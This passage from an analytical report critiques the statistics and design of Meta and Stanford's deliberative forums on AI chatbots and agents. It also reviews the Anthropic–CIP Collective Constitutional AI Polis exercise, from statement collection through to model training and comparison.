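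Changes in the control group also contribute to some of the strongest results. Germany's largest effect, +1.01, was on whether chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. Participants' ratings rose by 0.48 and the control group's fell by 0.53, so more than half of the effect comes from people who did not attend. Reports of a difference-in-differences should include both changes.

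To test whether deliberation brings people together, researchers also have to subtract the change in the control group. In *Beyond Polarization*, the variance of participants' ratings fell by 9.3 per cent on the typical question. In the control group it fell by 5.8 per cent, with decreases on 43 of the 44 questions. People with extreme ratings also tend to give milder ones the second time, whether or not they deliberate. The correlation measuring this tendency was 0.564 for participants and 0.526 for the control group, while purely random answers would have produced about 0.71. Deliberation did soften extreme views, but only slightly more than answering a second questionnaire did.

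### Thirty significant results out of 144

Without a control group, the Stanford report would show 53 significant changes. Subtracting the control group's movement leaves 25 of these significant and makes five others significant.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant changes among participants | 12 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 53 |
| Of these, still significant against the control group | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
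| Significant only against the control group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| All significant differences-in-differences | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| Expected by chance if the forum had no effect | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The United States has the most significant changes in the first row and the fewest in the fourth. The 12 American changes that lost significance may still be partly real, because subtracting a second group's average also adds that group's random error.

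The last row is calculated from the usual 5 per cent threshold. When there is no real change, a test at that level gives a false positive one time in twenty, so 144 tests would give an average of 7.2. Thirty is far more than that, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions. The American total is weaker evidence, because 36 independent tests would produce four or more significant results by chance about one time in ten. The tests also weren't independent, since the same people rated all 36 proposals, and this makes clusters of false positives more likely.

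Chang and colleagues mention no correction for running so many tests. A common one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It ranks results by p-value and sets a stricter threshold the more tests there are. Four of the 30 results have p-values below 0.001 and would pass. Six more lie between 0.001 and 0.01 and could pass, depending on their exact values, which the report does not give. The other 20 would almost certainly fail.

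Two of those 20 are the Spanish and American results on how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, and these are hard to interpret in any case. The analysis averages the option numbers, which run from 1 for "every time" to 4 for never. This gives the published American average of 2.18 only if "don't know" is scored as 5, one step beyond never.

Three of the four strongest results concern chat history, and the pattern recurs across countries:

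| Proposal | | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Participants | −1.06 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| | Control group | +0.09 | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| | Difference | **−1.15** | −0.46 | **−0.49** | **−0.60** |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete the history | Participants | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.83 | +0.52 |
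| | Control group | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| | Difference | **+0.57** | +0.33 | **+0.99** | **+0.51** |

Differences in bold are statistically significant. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, deliberation lowered support for secret use and raised support for use that people know about and control. The differences in Germany were in the same direction but not significant. YouGov recruited each country's sample separately, so a false positive in one country would not make a false positive in another more likely. The repeated result is therefore better evidence than any single p-value, and a company that wanted to act on one finding about what deliberation changed should choose this one.

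Deliberation had a less consistent effect on support for using past conversations when the user merely knows about it. The effect was +0.90 in Spain, but almost half of that came from a fall in the control group. It was close to zero in Brazil and the United States, and −0.39 in Germany. The option to delete the history seems to have mattered to participants outside Spain.

### What a missing effect can and cannot show

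The other 114 comparisons showed no significant effect. Whether this means deliberation made no difference to those opinions depends on how small an effect the forum could have detected.

For the United States, a rough estimate needs only the sizes of the two groups and how much individual changes vary. Chang and colleagues list 393 participants and, in the tables of changes, 244 people in the control group. They don't publish the spread of individual changes, so the following calculation assumes a standard deviation of 3 points on the 0–10 scale. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

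3 × √(1/393 + 1/244) ≈ 0.245

A result has to be about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.48 points, from zero to be significant. The published results fit this assumption well. Excluding the question on reminders, which uses a different scale, the smallest significant American effect is 0.51 and the largest non-significant one is 0.44.

A true effect of exactly 0.48 points would reach significance only about half the time, because random error pushes the estimate down as often as up. For the usual target of an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 0.7 points. None of the American estimates is that large. If deliberation moved American opinion on a proposal by 0.3 points, the result from a forum of this size would not be significant more than three times out of four.

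The American estimate for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship is +0.25, with a margin of 0.48 either way. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.7, so they do not establish that deliberation left opinion unchanged. Other null results are more informative. The American estimate for chatbots using past conversations with the user's knowledge is 0.00, and the same margin rules out an effect as large as Spain's 0.90.

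Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the true effect were 0.3, only estimates above 0.48 would be significant, so every significant estimate would overstate the effect by at least 60 per cent. The American figure of −0.60 for secret use may well overstate the effect for this reason, even if the direction is right.

On the same assumptions, reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes about 565 people in each group, and 0.3 points takes about 1,570. Control group members only fill in two questionnaires, so they cost much less than people who take part in discussions. With 393 participants, a control group of 1,000 would have lowered the detectable effect from 0.7 to 0.5 points.

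Participants' answers can also change while the group's average stays stable. In *Beyond Polarization*, pairs of participants swapped order only slightly more often than pairs in the control group, but this difference appeared on 41 of the 44 questions, including many where the average hardly moved.

### Who answered the second survey

*Beyond Polarization* reports that interested people were randomly assigned to the forum or the control group. Chang and colleagues write only that YouGov's respondents "were assigned", and neither account explains how this was done. According to *Risk of Bias in Experiments, Quasi-Experiments and Natural Experiments Across Disciplines*, an assessor needs to know how the researchers generated the random numbers and how they kept recruiters from influencing who went into each group.

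Even a perfect lottery would ensure a fair comparison only between everyone invited and the whole control group. The published comparison is between the 39 per cent of invited people who took part and the 74 per cent of the control group who filled in the second questionnaire. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than answering a survey, and people willing to do it may also be more open to changing their minds or follow AI news more closely. If so, their opinions might have shifted differently from the control group's even without the forum.

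The organisers could have kept the random comparison that the lottery created by sending the second survey to everyone they had invited, including those who didn't attend. Suppose the average rating of all invited people had moved 0.23 points further than the control group's. If the invitation had no effect on people who didn't attend, the whole difference would come from the 39 per cent who did, and the average effect on them would be 0.23 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.6 points. YouGov sent the second survey only to attendees and the control group, so nobody can do this calculation for the 2023 forum.

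The first survey provides a partial check on whether participants and the control group started with similar opinions. In Brazil, Spain and the United States combined, their averages differed significantly on six of 108 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance, so low turnout did not noticeably distort the starting opinions there. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, compared with about two expected by chance.

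German participants were more cautious than the control group. They were less favourable to romance with chatbots, undisclosed humanlike design and the use of people's online activity, and more favourable to peer-reviewed sources. Chang and colleagues call these gaps small and point out that both groups were on the same side of the midpoint. But the largest gap, 1.1 points on romance, is bigger than any effect they found in Germany.

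The subtraction removes a lasting gap of this kind. A gap that partly reflects chance is a problem, because a group whose first average was unusually high or low tends to return towards its normal level (regression to the mean). *Assessing the effect of a regional integrated care model over ten years*, a methods paper on health care, describes how this drift makes a comparison with controls unfair and recommends comparing groups that started from similar levels.

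Five of Germany's eight significant effects are on proposals where the participants and the control group differed significantly at the start. In all five, the participants moved towards or past the control group's starting level, or the control group moved towards theirs. The rise in support for romance is one of these effects. Across all 13 proposals with such a gap, however, the effect worked to close the gap on eight, widened it on four and did neither on one. Regression to the mean would produce more closing than widening, but eight to four is weak evidence for it. It may explain some of the German effects, though not necessarily all.

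In the United States, three of the four significant effects closed a gap between participants and the control group. Participants' support for using chat history that people know about and can delete rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group stayed at 7.49. Regression to the mean could produce such a rise, so the American result on deletion is less convincing than it first appears. The American result on secret use is more convincing because both groups started at about 5.1. The Brazilian result on secret use is more convincing still, because participants were already more opposed than the control group and the gap widened, whereas regression to the mean would have narrowed it.

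With each person's two answers, Stanford could largely settle the matter by comparing participants with controls who had given similar ratings the first time.

### Claims without a control comparison

Alice Siu took the rise in participants' favourable views of AI as evidence for informed discussion, but Chang and colleagues never compare it with any change in the control group. The control group completed the same surveys, so the comparison should be possible. Without it, the rise can't be attributed to the forum, because opinion of AI might have been improving among everyone who took the surveys.

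The gains in knowledge have no control comparison either, but they are harder to attribute to other causes. The briefing very probably explains much of a gain as large as Germany's on hallucinations, although people may also look up an answer after a quiz.

The control comparison also omits the general question on which Spanish support for humanlike chatbots rose by 16 points. It does include a closely related proposal, to make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows. Spanish participants' average rating of that proposal rose by 0.90, compared with 0.20 in the control group, so deliberation probably caused much of the Spanish shift. But Chang and colleagues publish only average ratings for the control group, so nobody can adjust the 16-point rise, or any other change in the percentage in favour, for change that would have happened without deliberation.

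The gap matters when others build on the results. The standard that Hewitt and colleagues use for language models includes four American shifts larger than half a point, and two of these fall below that size once the control group's change is subtracted. Their own experiment offers some indirect reassurance. A control group rated the same proposals twice but talked to a chatbot about travel in between, and its shifts showed no significant association with those at Meta's forum. If the forum's shifts came only from answering twice, the travel group should have shown some of them too. But that group had only about 85 people per topic, so this is another null result that proves little.

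One of OpenAI's grant teams used a simpler test, comparing participants' answers before and after a dialogue. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that participants were more likely after the dialogue to think the public has useful insights for guiding AI assistants. Support for a policy also rose after people had evaluated its clauses one by one. Both increases occurred every time the team measured them, so random error is an unlikely explanation. But the team compared participants only with themselves, so it could not separate the effect of the dialogue from that of answering the same question twice in one sitting, perhaps with a sense of which answer the organisers hoped for.

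In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee write that many teams found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". They conclude that a public process should look for values that are hard to change and run often enough to detect real shifts in views. They give no figures and don't name the teams, so it is unclear whether the same people changed their answers or different people took part on different days. Either would be a problem for an organiser who surveys people before and after a weekend of deliberation and attributes the whole difference to the deliberation.

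Surveying both groups twice before the event would show how much opinion drifts without deliberation, and whether participants and the control group drift together, as the parallel-trends assumption requires. Averaging the two surveys would also give a more stable baseline and reduce regression to the mean.

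## Repeating the forum on AI agents in 2024 and 2025

The 2023 forum turned participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States against chatbots that secretly use past conversations, and made them more favourable to memory that users know about and can delete. One forum cannot show whether people elsewhere would react the same way, or feel the same about other products. Meta and Stanford held a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, and Stanford organised one for six companies in November 2025. Both were about AI agents, which can act on what they remember.

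### The 2024 forum

Participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how agents should interact with users and provide "proactive, personalized experiences". A proactive agent offers help or starts a task without being asked. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta wanted to hear from the Global South and to move from general principles to specific trade-offs.

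Participants had more time for each proposal than in 2023 because there were 19 proposals instead of 38. Gelauff and colleagues list three hours of scheduled discussion in three parts. With the platform's usual settings, that would leave about six minutes per proposal after instructions and question-writing, compared with just under four in 2023. The 911 people who entered a discussion room spent about two hours there on average, the same as in 2023. The results cover 887 of them because Stanford's reports include only people who completed both surveys.

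Meta calls these 887 people a representative sample. CDDRL uses the same phrase, but when it describes the data, it claims the sample is representative only for gender. Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so Nigerians and South Africans presumably had to use English, and Indians English or Hindi. That excludes many people in all three countries, and probably a larger share of those with little schooling.

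Participants became more positive about AI everywhere, though hardly at all in South Africa. The table shows the percentage who thought AI has a positive impact on their lives, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab calculates from three questions about everyday life, work and personal life.

| | India | Nigeria | Saudi Arabia | South Africa | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 71.3 → 83.1 | 77.2 → 88.7 | 75.5 → 83.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 | 76.0 → 87.8 |

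More participants had also used AI by the end. In Turkey the share rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent, according to CDDRL. Participants became more likely to agree that agents help people become more creative and save companies time and money, and fewer thought that more proactive agents are intrusive. These changes would all favour companies that sell agents. But fewer participants also thought that AI will reduce loneliness, whereas agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in Spain and Germany the year before. CDDRL doesn't give the size of these shifts in agreement or name the countries where they occurred.

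CDDRL reports participants' preferences on the proposals but not which of them deliberation changed. Participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour, rather than having memory on by default or being asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something, disclose the tasks they complete, and tell users when picking up on emotional cues. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a relationship if the other person knows. Ratings did not differ consistently by gender, unlike in 2023, when Spanish and American men and women were almost 20 points apart on romance with chatbots.

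The shorter summaries word some of these conditions differently or leave them out. Meta writes that participants supported agents remembering conversations "as long as" transparency and user controls are in place, while the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes "especially if". Meta's wording implies that support depends on the controls, whereas Stanford's implies that people would support memory without them but prefer to have them. A product team deciding whether memory may be on by default needs to know which is true, and only the percentages for each proposal can show this. The Stanford lab also reports that participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, but doesn't mention that they wanted to know when this is happening.

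### What the 2024 control group can add

The control group had 1,033 people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the group's main purpose as demonstrating that any changes after deliberation result from the event. This description assumes the result that a control group is meant to test. In 2023, 28 of the 53 significant changes among participants were no longer significant after subtracting the control group's change.

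CDDRL reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes to AI, which makes the comparison fairer than it was in Germany in 2023. But the summaries from Stanford and Meta do not report how the control group changed, so some of the rises in the table may have happened without the forum.

The forum was also smaller in each country than the 2023 forum. An equal split across countries would give each about 177 participants and 207 controls. If individual changes varied as much as assumed in the calculation for the 2023 American results, the forum could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 points or more on a 0–10 scale, compared with 0.7 for the United States in 2023. Few effects in 2023 were that large. A national result of "no significant change" from 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that deliberation had no effect, even with the control group's figures.

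### The industry-wide forum

Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal were the first companies to join the 2025 forum, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised them better "product market fit", more trust from users and closer relations across the industry in support of common standards. The forum's two guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The second is an ordinary market research question, and organisers should keep such questions separate from those about what companies should be allowed to do.

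The 503 participants came from India and the United States. Reviewers of the briefing materials included CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Indian academics, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. Using the same people for both is convenient, but it makes an argument that the reviewers overlooked less likely to come up in the expert session. Gelauff and colleagues list two and a half hours of scheduled discussion, and the average participant attended about 1.7 hours of it.

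According to Meta, participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to letting agents act alone with privacy safeguards and a requirement for users to give final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Like the 2024 participants, they preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but they wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of inferring it from location or language.

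Neither Meta's account nor CDDRL's gives percentages or compares the two surveys, so they do not establish which views changed. CDDRL writes that participants indicated their openness to higher-risk uses "in deliberation", which could mean in the second survey or in the discussions. The difference matters because the 2023 discussions made Spaniards and Brazilians sound far more united against romantic chatbots than the survey showed. There is also no known control group, so the findings are best read as what participants thought after deliberating, not as evidence of how deliberating affected their views.

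### Approval with conditions

In all three forums, participants accepted a capability if users knew about it and could control it, and objected when it worked without users' knowledge. This held for chat history and humanlike chatbots in 2023, for memory, emotional cues and help with relationships in 2024, and for financial and medical tasks in 2025.

The way the organisers write proposals may explain part of the pattern. If participants rate "the agent remembers you" and "the agent remembers you and you can delete it" separately, the second will nearly always do better, because it adds a safeguard without mentioning any drawbacks. In a real product, the safeguard means extra prompts, slower service or a longer settings menu. A high rating for the safeguarded version doesn't show that people would accept those drawbacks.

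Meta's separate forum on AI glasses, also in November 2025, included one proposal that did mention a cost. The forum had 319 American participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports another 250 in India. The table shows the American results, with a second column that leaves out "don't know" answers.

| Proposal | In favour, all participants | In favour, among those with an opinion |
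|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide by themselves when to capture | 18.2 → 16.0 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| The glasses work out what to capture, but interrupt the user to ask permission | 41.3 → 46.0 | 48.5 → 48.1 |
| The user controls when the glasses process the surroundings, and they capture only on request | 72.5 → 85.5 | 80.6 → 87.2 |

The second proposal requires the user's consent before anything happens, yet fewer than half of participants supported it, and support among those with an opinion did not rise after deliberation. Participants may have disliked the interruptions, or the idea of glasses that constantly monitor for something to record. In either case, "informed and in control" is too vague to serve as a design rule. Most participants wanted to start the recording themselves, which a permission prompt does not let them do.

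Participants also did not want users to be in charge everywhere. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules on AI glasses rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent. The average rating rose by 1.3 points, more than for any other proposal in the American report. For use in public, 67.9 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves on the basis of social norms, but 64.5 per cent also opposed having no rules. These answers are compatible if participants counted norms as rules, but they do not show whether participants wanted a law.

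Most of the pattern was visible before anyone deliberated. On the glasses, support for full user control was already 54 points higher than support for automatic capture, and the gap grew to almost 70. The gap between the average ratings also grew, from 4.8 to 6.2 points. A company that only wanted to know whether users prefer control could have learned it from an ordinary survey. The glasses forum had a control group, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab uses it in the American report only to compare the two groups' starting opinions, so it is unclear how much of the widening is due to deliberation.

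### Why the later forums are not replications

A strict replication would put the same questionnaire and briefing to a new sample from the same population, soon after the original. None of the 2024 countries had taken part in 2023, and the 2024 proposals were about agents instead of chatbots. If Nigerians in 2024 were more relaxed about memory than Germans in 2023, the reason could be the country, the product, the wording or a year of experience with AI. India took part in both forums on agents, and the United States in 2023 and 2025, so these two countries offer the best chance of comparing results over time.

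For the United States, Stanford compares the share of participants who think AI has a positive impact on their lives. Before deliberation, it was 49.8 per cent in 2023 and 38.2 per cent at the glasses forum in 2025. After deliberation, it was 54.4 and 47.2 per cent. Americans were therefore less positive after a weekend of deliberation in 2025 than before deliberation in 2023. Sampling error alone would rarely produce the 11.6-point gap between the two figures from before deliberation, although differences in recruitment could. In its text, Stanford gives the fall in the figures after deliberation as 9.7 points and attributes the 2025 result to the industry-wide forum, but its table shows a fall of 7.2 points and uses the result from the glasses forum.

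The gain in knowledge about hallucinations was much more stable. Correct answers among Americans rose by 15.6 points in 2023 and by 16.6 points in 2025, from 38.4 to 55.0 per cent. Both times, the briefing failed to teach participants what kind of data developers use to train language models. After the glasses forum, only 13.4 per cent of Americans could answer that question correctly, up from 12.0 per cent before it. Organisers can expect a weekend forum to teach people a new term, but not how the technology works.

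One advantage of the changes between forums is that a preference for control that appears in nine countries and for several products is unlikely to be a quirk of Brazilian chatbot users. But the same university lab ran every forum on the same platform, with Meta as a sponsor and proposals in a similar style, so a bias from any of these would recur just as a real preference would. An organiser planning a series could keep five or six proposals word for word in every round and have another team write some of the rest. According to CDDRL, Stanford's plans for a 2026 industry-wide forum emphasise more companies and a wider scope.

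### Changes after feedback

After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced several changes in response to feedback. Meta would publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what it had found and how Meta had responded. Until then, participants could spend a weekend advising Meta without learning whether it had considered their advice.

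Meta also agreed to support a group of independent researchers who would evaluate the forums' data and publish their findings. This may be the most useful change for judging the results, because Stanford's reports give only percentages and averages. *Beyond Polarization* already uses individual answers from the 2022 and 2023 forums, but two of its authors helped develop the platform.

Other changes added more AI to the process. Stanford's software can now group the questions from all the discussion rooms within minutes and select a set for the experts, so participants can go straight to the expert session. According to Gelauff and colleagues, organisers can use either participants' own questions or questions that an AI system writes to represent each group. The second option may cover more concerns, but the experts then answer questions that no participant asked. At the glasses forum, participants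 could also consult a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5 per cent of the American participants did. The forum's measured effects therefore include any influence of the chatbot's explanations, which makes them harder to compare with the effects of earlier forums.

CDDRL says the industry-wide forum aims to produce informed opinion that can provide "durable steers" for a fast-moving technology. A survey at the end of the event cannot show whether opinions last. Stanford could check this with little extra effort by sending the original questionnaire with the invitation to the calls with past participants and giving it to the control group as well.

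## Collecting statements and votes without discussion: Anthropic's Polis exercise

Anthropic and CIP's 2023 Polis exercise produced a trained language model, whereas Meta's forums ended in reports. The participants never talked to each other, so the exercise shows what a company can do with public input collected without discussion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise in enough detail to follow each step.

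### Recruiting voters and collecting statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow the team to balance the sample by race.

Prospective participants first answered two screening questions, about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and which news they had read in the past four months. Only people who ticked generative AI or ChatGPT both times could take part. In pilots without this filter, participants had sent in confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter required much more than having heard of it. Participants may have matched the public in age and income, but all of them already followed AI. Anthropic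 and CIP thus excluded the people who would have most needed background information, whereas Meta sent its participants a briefing pack.

Participants opened a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", with short instructions and a list of frequently asked questions. Polis then showed them one statement at a time, and they could agree, disagree or pass.

The team wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on, adapting seven from the constitution Anthropic already used. Some were hard to object to, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Others were meant to be controversial, such as one prioritizing the common good over individual rights and one favouring individual liberty over collective welfare. Participants could add a statement of their own only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there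 were fewer than 30. The first contributors must therefore have voted on all 21 seeds before writing anything.

Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, since the public's statements soon outnumbered them. The finished constitution only partly supports this. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in it, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Fewer than half of all statements were included too, so the seeds had no obvious advantage, but the organisers still wrote at least part of nine of the public's 75 principles.

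Participants submitted 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them, using criteria the team had set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that were technically infeasible or concerned product features rather than values. Where it could, it reworded statements instead of removing them. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

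Removing three quarters of the statements is a lot even for Polis. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that moderators of the open-ended ones rejected 45 per cent of participants' statements. Spam and duplicates may explain most of the difference, but some removals depended on judgement. CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. The results therefore don't answer whether an AI should report crimes, which is still a question of values.

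The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 38,252 votes and an average of 34 per person, but with 1,002 participants the average would be 38. Their two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 members, add up to 1,094 people instead of 1,002. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the results, explains the second discrepancy by noting that the figure showing the groups uses data from before the team removed invalid participants. The vote total probably also predates that removal, since an average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people. Anyone reusing these numbers should recalculate them from the cleaned data, which the team published.

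### How Polis groups voters and scores agreement

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Most cells stay empty. Anthropic's participants voted on about 13 per cent of the 275 statements, with 34 to 38 votes each. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reports a higher average, 18.2 per cent, for 18 other Polis datasets.

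The software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. It then finds the two directions in which the votes vary most (principal component analysis) and uses them to place every participant on a flat map, where people who voted alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two, three, four or five clusters, whichever number separates people best.

Polis sorted participants in Anthropic's exercise into two groups, but these groups are weak evidence about how Americans divide on AI. Two is the lowest number the software considers, and Polis found two groups in three quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's data for which it reported a number. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, the result differed from Polis's in 42 of 112 conversations, because Polis builds each update on the one before. The groups are still useful for checking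 whether support for a statement is lopsided.

Polis uses the groups to calculate group-aware consensus (GAC), which is the estimated chance that a member of one group agrees with a statement, multiplied by the same chance for every other group:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g

P(agree | g, s) = (number in group g who agree with s + 1) / (number in group g who voted on s + 2)

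The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate close to one half while few people have voted. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

Suppose 98 members of Group A vote on a statement and 89 agree. Group A's estimate is 90/100, or 0.9. In Group B, 39 out of 48 agree, which gives 40/50, or 0.8. The statement's group-aware consensus is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just under the 0.723 needed to enter the public constitution. If 40 of the 48 had agreed, Group B's estimate would have been 0.82 and the score 0.738, enough for inclusion.

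The 38,252 votes average 139 for each of the 275 statements, with about 49 of those from the smaller group. With so few votes, a score of 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly 0.11 either way. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off that chance determined whether they became principles.

Polis also shows some statements more often than others, favouring those that are new, that help to separate the groups, or that people tend to agree with. Gelauff calculates that, under the formula Polis used in 2023, a statement with ten "agree" votes was 121 times as likely to be shown next as one with ten "disagree" votes, other things being equal. Unless the team changed this part of the software, unpopular statements received fewer votes than average, which made their scores less reliable.

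The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90 per cent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.66 with four. An organiser therefore cannot reuse the 0.723 cut-off in another exercise.

### From statements to training principles

Anthropic's training method uses a constitution to compare responses. The model being trained writes two responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Training on many of these choices makes the first model more likely to produce the kind of response that gets picked.

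The team did not know how this training would handle a constitution much longer or more repetitive than Anthropic's existing one, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution. They counted 95 different ideas in its 58 principles, so they took public statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they also had 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 reflects the length of Anthropic's document rather than any view of how much public support a principle should have.

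Three people then merged similar statements, which left the 75 principles that Anthropic published in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The team did not want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But repetition can also show what people care about most, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether it made the right trade-off. In the table of merged statements, the row on diversity lists two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently because of a copying error, so readers cannot trace the principle on accepting all kinds of people back to its source statements.

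Finally, Anthropic reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This small change can alter what a rule does. Participants who agreed that the AI "should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" voted for a ban, but under the resulting principle the second model is to choose the response that endorses them least, even if both endorse torture.

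Anthropic published a list of its judgement calls, which makes the exercise unusually easy to criticise. The table combines that list with the account by Huang and colleagues.

| Step | What the team did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Sampled US adults by age, gender, income and region | Advertised on social media or approached AI affinity groups |
| Screening | Admitted only people who had read and talked about generative AI | Taught newcomers first |
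| Platform | Used Polis | Used All Our Ideas, for which it had built a prototype |
| Seeds | Wrote 21, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution | Chosen a different set |
| Moderation | Left it to CIP, under agreed criteria | Drawn the line elsewhere on irrelevant or infeasible statements |
| Cut-off | Matched the 95 ideas in the Standard constitution | Kept every statement and weighted it by consensus |
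| Duplicates | Merged them | Kept them, so that popular ideas counted for more |
| Wording | Rewrote statements as instructions | Quoted each statement unchanged inside a fixed template |
| Training prompts | Used the same set for both models | Written prompts to suit the public's principles |

The choice of platform may have limited what Anthropic could learn from the exercise. Another platform, All Our Ideas, shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, consider All Our Ideas ideal when participants broadly agree with all the ideas but have different priorities. Anthropic's participants did agree with most of the statements, so paired choices might have revealed which principles they would put first, which the Polis votes cannot show.

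### Comparing the two constitutions and the two models

Huang and colleagues tagged every principle with a word or two and found that about 50 per cent of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It has no close match for Anthropic's principle against giving the impression of medical expertise. A seed statement said the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, but that statement did not make it into the constitution.

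Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds, so that only the constitutions differed.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" in the published table, "harmlessness" in the text, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

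The two models were practically equal in knowledge and mathematics. The last row gives Elo scores, which summarise how often human raters preferred one model's responses to another's. If the label in the published table is right, the Standard model was more harmful. But Huang and colleagues describe the same scores in the text as harmlessness, which would make it less harmful, and then conclude that people found it slightly more "helpful", presumably a slip for "harmless". The second reading is more likely, because the raters were picking the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference in its announcement. Either way, the 22-point gap is small, since it means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 times out of 100.

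The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark measures this with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, to test whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary between training runs.

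On political questions, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the Standard model's, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. Following the public's wish for impartiality can therefore make a model's answers less similar to the public's.

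CIP counted the Public model's lower bias and equal performance as a success. These results show that a constitution from outside the company need not make a model worse, but they don't show whether the Public model did what participants wanted. The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and the people who compared the models were paid raters from another company, Surge AI. Nothing suggests that the participants ever tried the model trained on their rules.

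### Why the exercise was not deliberation

Anthropic's announcement called the exercise an "online deliberation process", and its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023) used almost the same words. Huang and colleagues are less consistent. They call Polis a platform for online deliberation and recommend giving more time to "the deliberation phase" in communities that know little about AI. But they also suggest "enabling deliberation between participants, rather than just contributing individual statements and voting" as future work, which implies that participants had not deliberated.

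Participants in Anthropic's Polis exercise voted without deliberating. Polis has no reply function, so they could not answer arguments with counter-arguments, which Fishkin and Luskin's conditions for deliberation require. Nobody presented the arguments on each side, and there were no experts to question.

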